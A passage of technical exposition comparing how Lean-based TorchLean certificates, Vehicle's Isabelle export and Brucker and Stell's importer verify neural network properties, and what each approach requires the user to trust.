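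Certificates also reduce the work. An outside program searches for evidence, such as bounds on each layer, and Lean checks it against the shared representation. Checking bounds still means going through the layers, but it can take much less computation than finding good ones. The user has to trust Lean, the checker and the definition of the network, but not the search. If any part of the check runs outside the kernel, such as compiled floating-point code, the user has to trust that too.

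*TorchLean* also supports a wider range of layers than Brucker and Stell's importer, including convolution and attention, and its models include Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. However, Lean may not be able to check a useful property of a large Transformer in an acceptable time.

Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks, avoids the calculation inside the proof assistant. Its 2026 Isabelle export represents the network as an abstract function without weights. An external verifier establishes a property of the actual network, and the Isabelle theory assumes it. A user can build on that assumption to prove, for instance, that a controller containing the network keeps a vehicle on the road.

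Isabelle's checking time therefore does not depend on the number of weights, and the external verifier sets the limit on network size. The user has to trust the verifier, including its arithmetic, and trust that it checked the right network file and the same property that Isabelle assumes. Brucker and Stell's approach requires similar trust in the importer, but their definition contains the weights, so a user can run it and compare its outputs with TensorFlow's, which is not possible with an abstract function.
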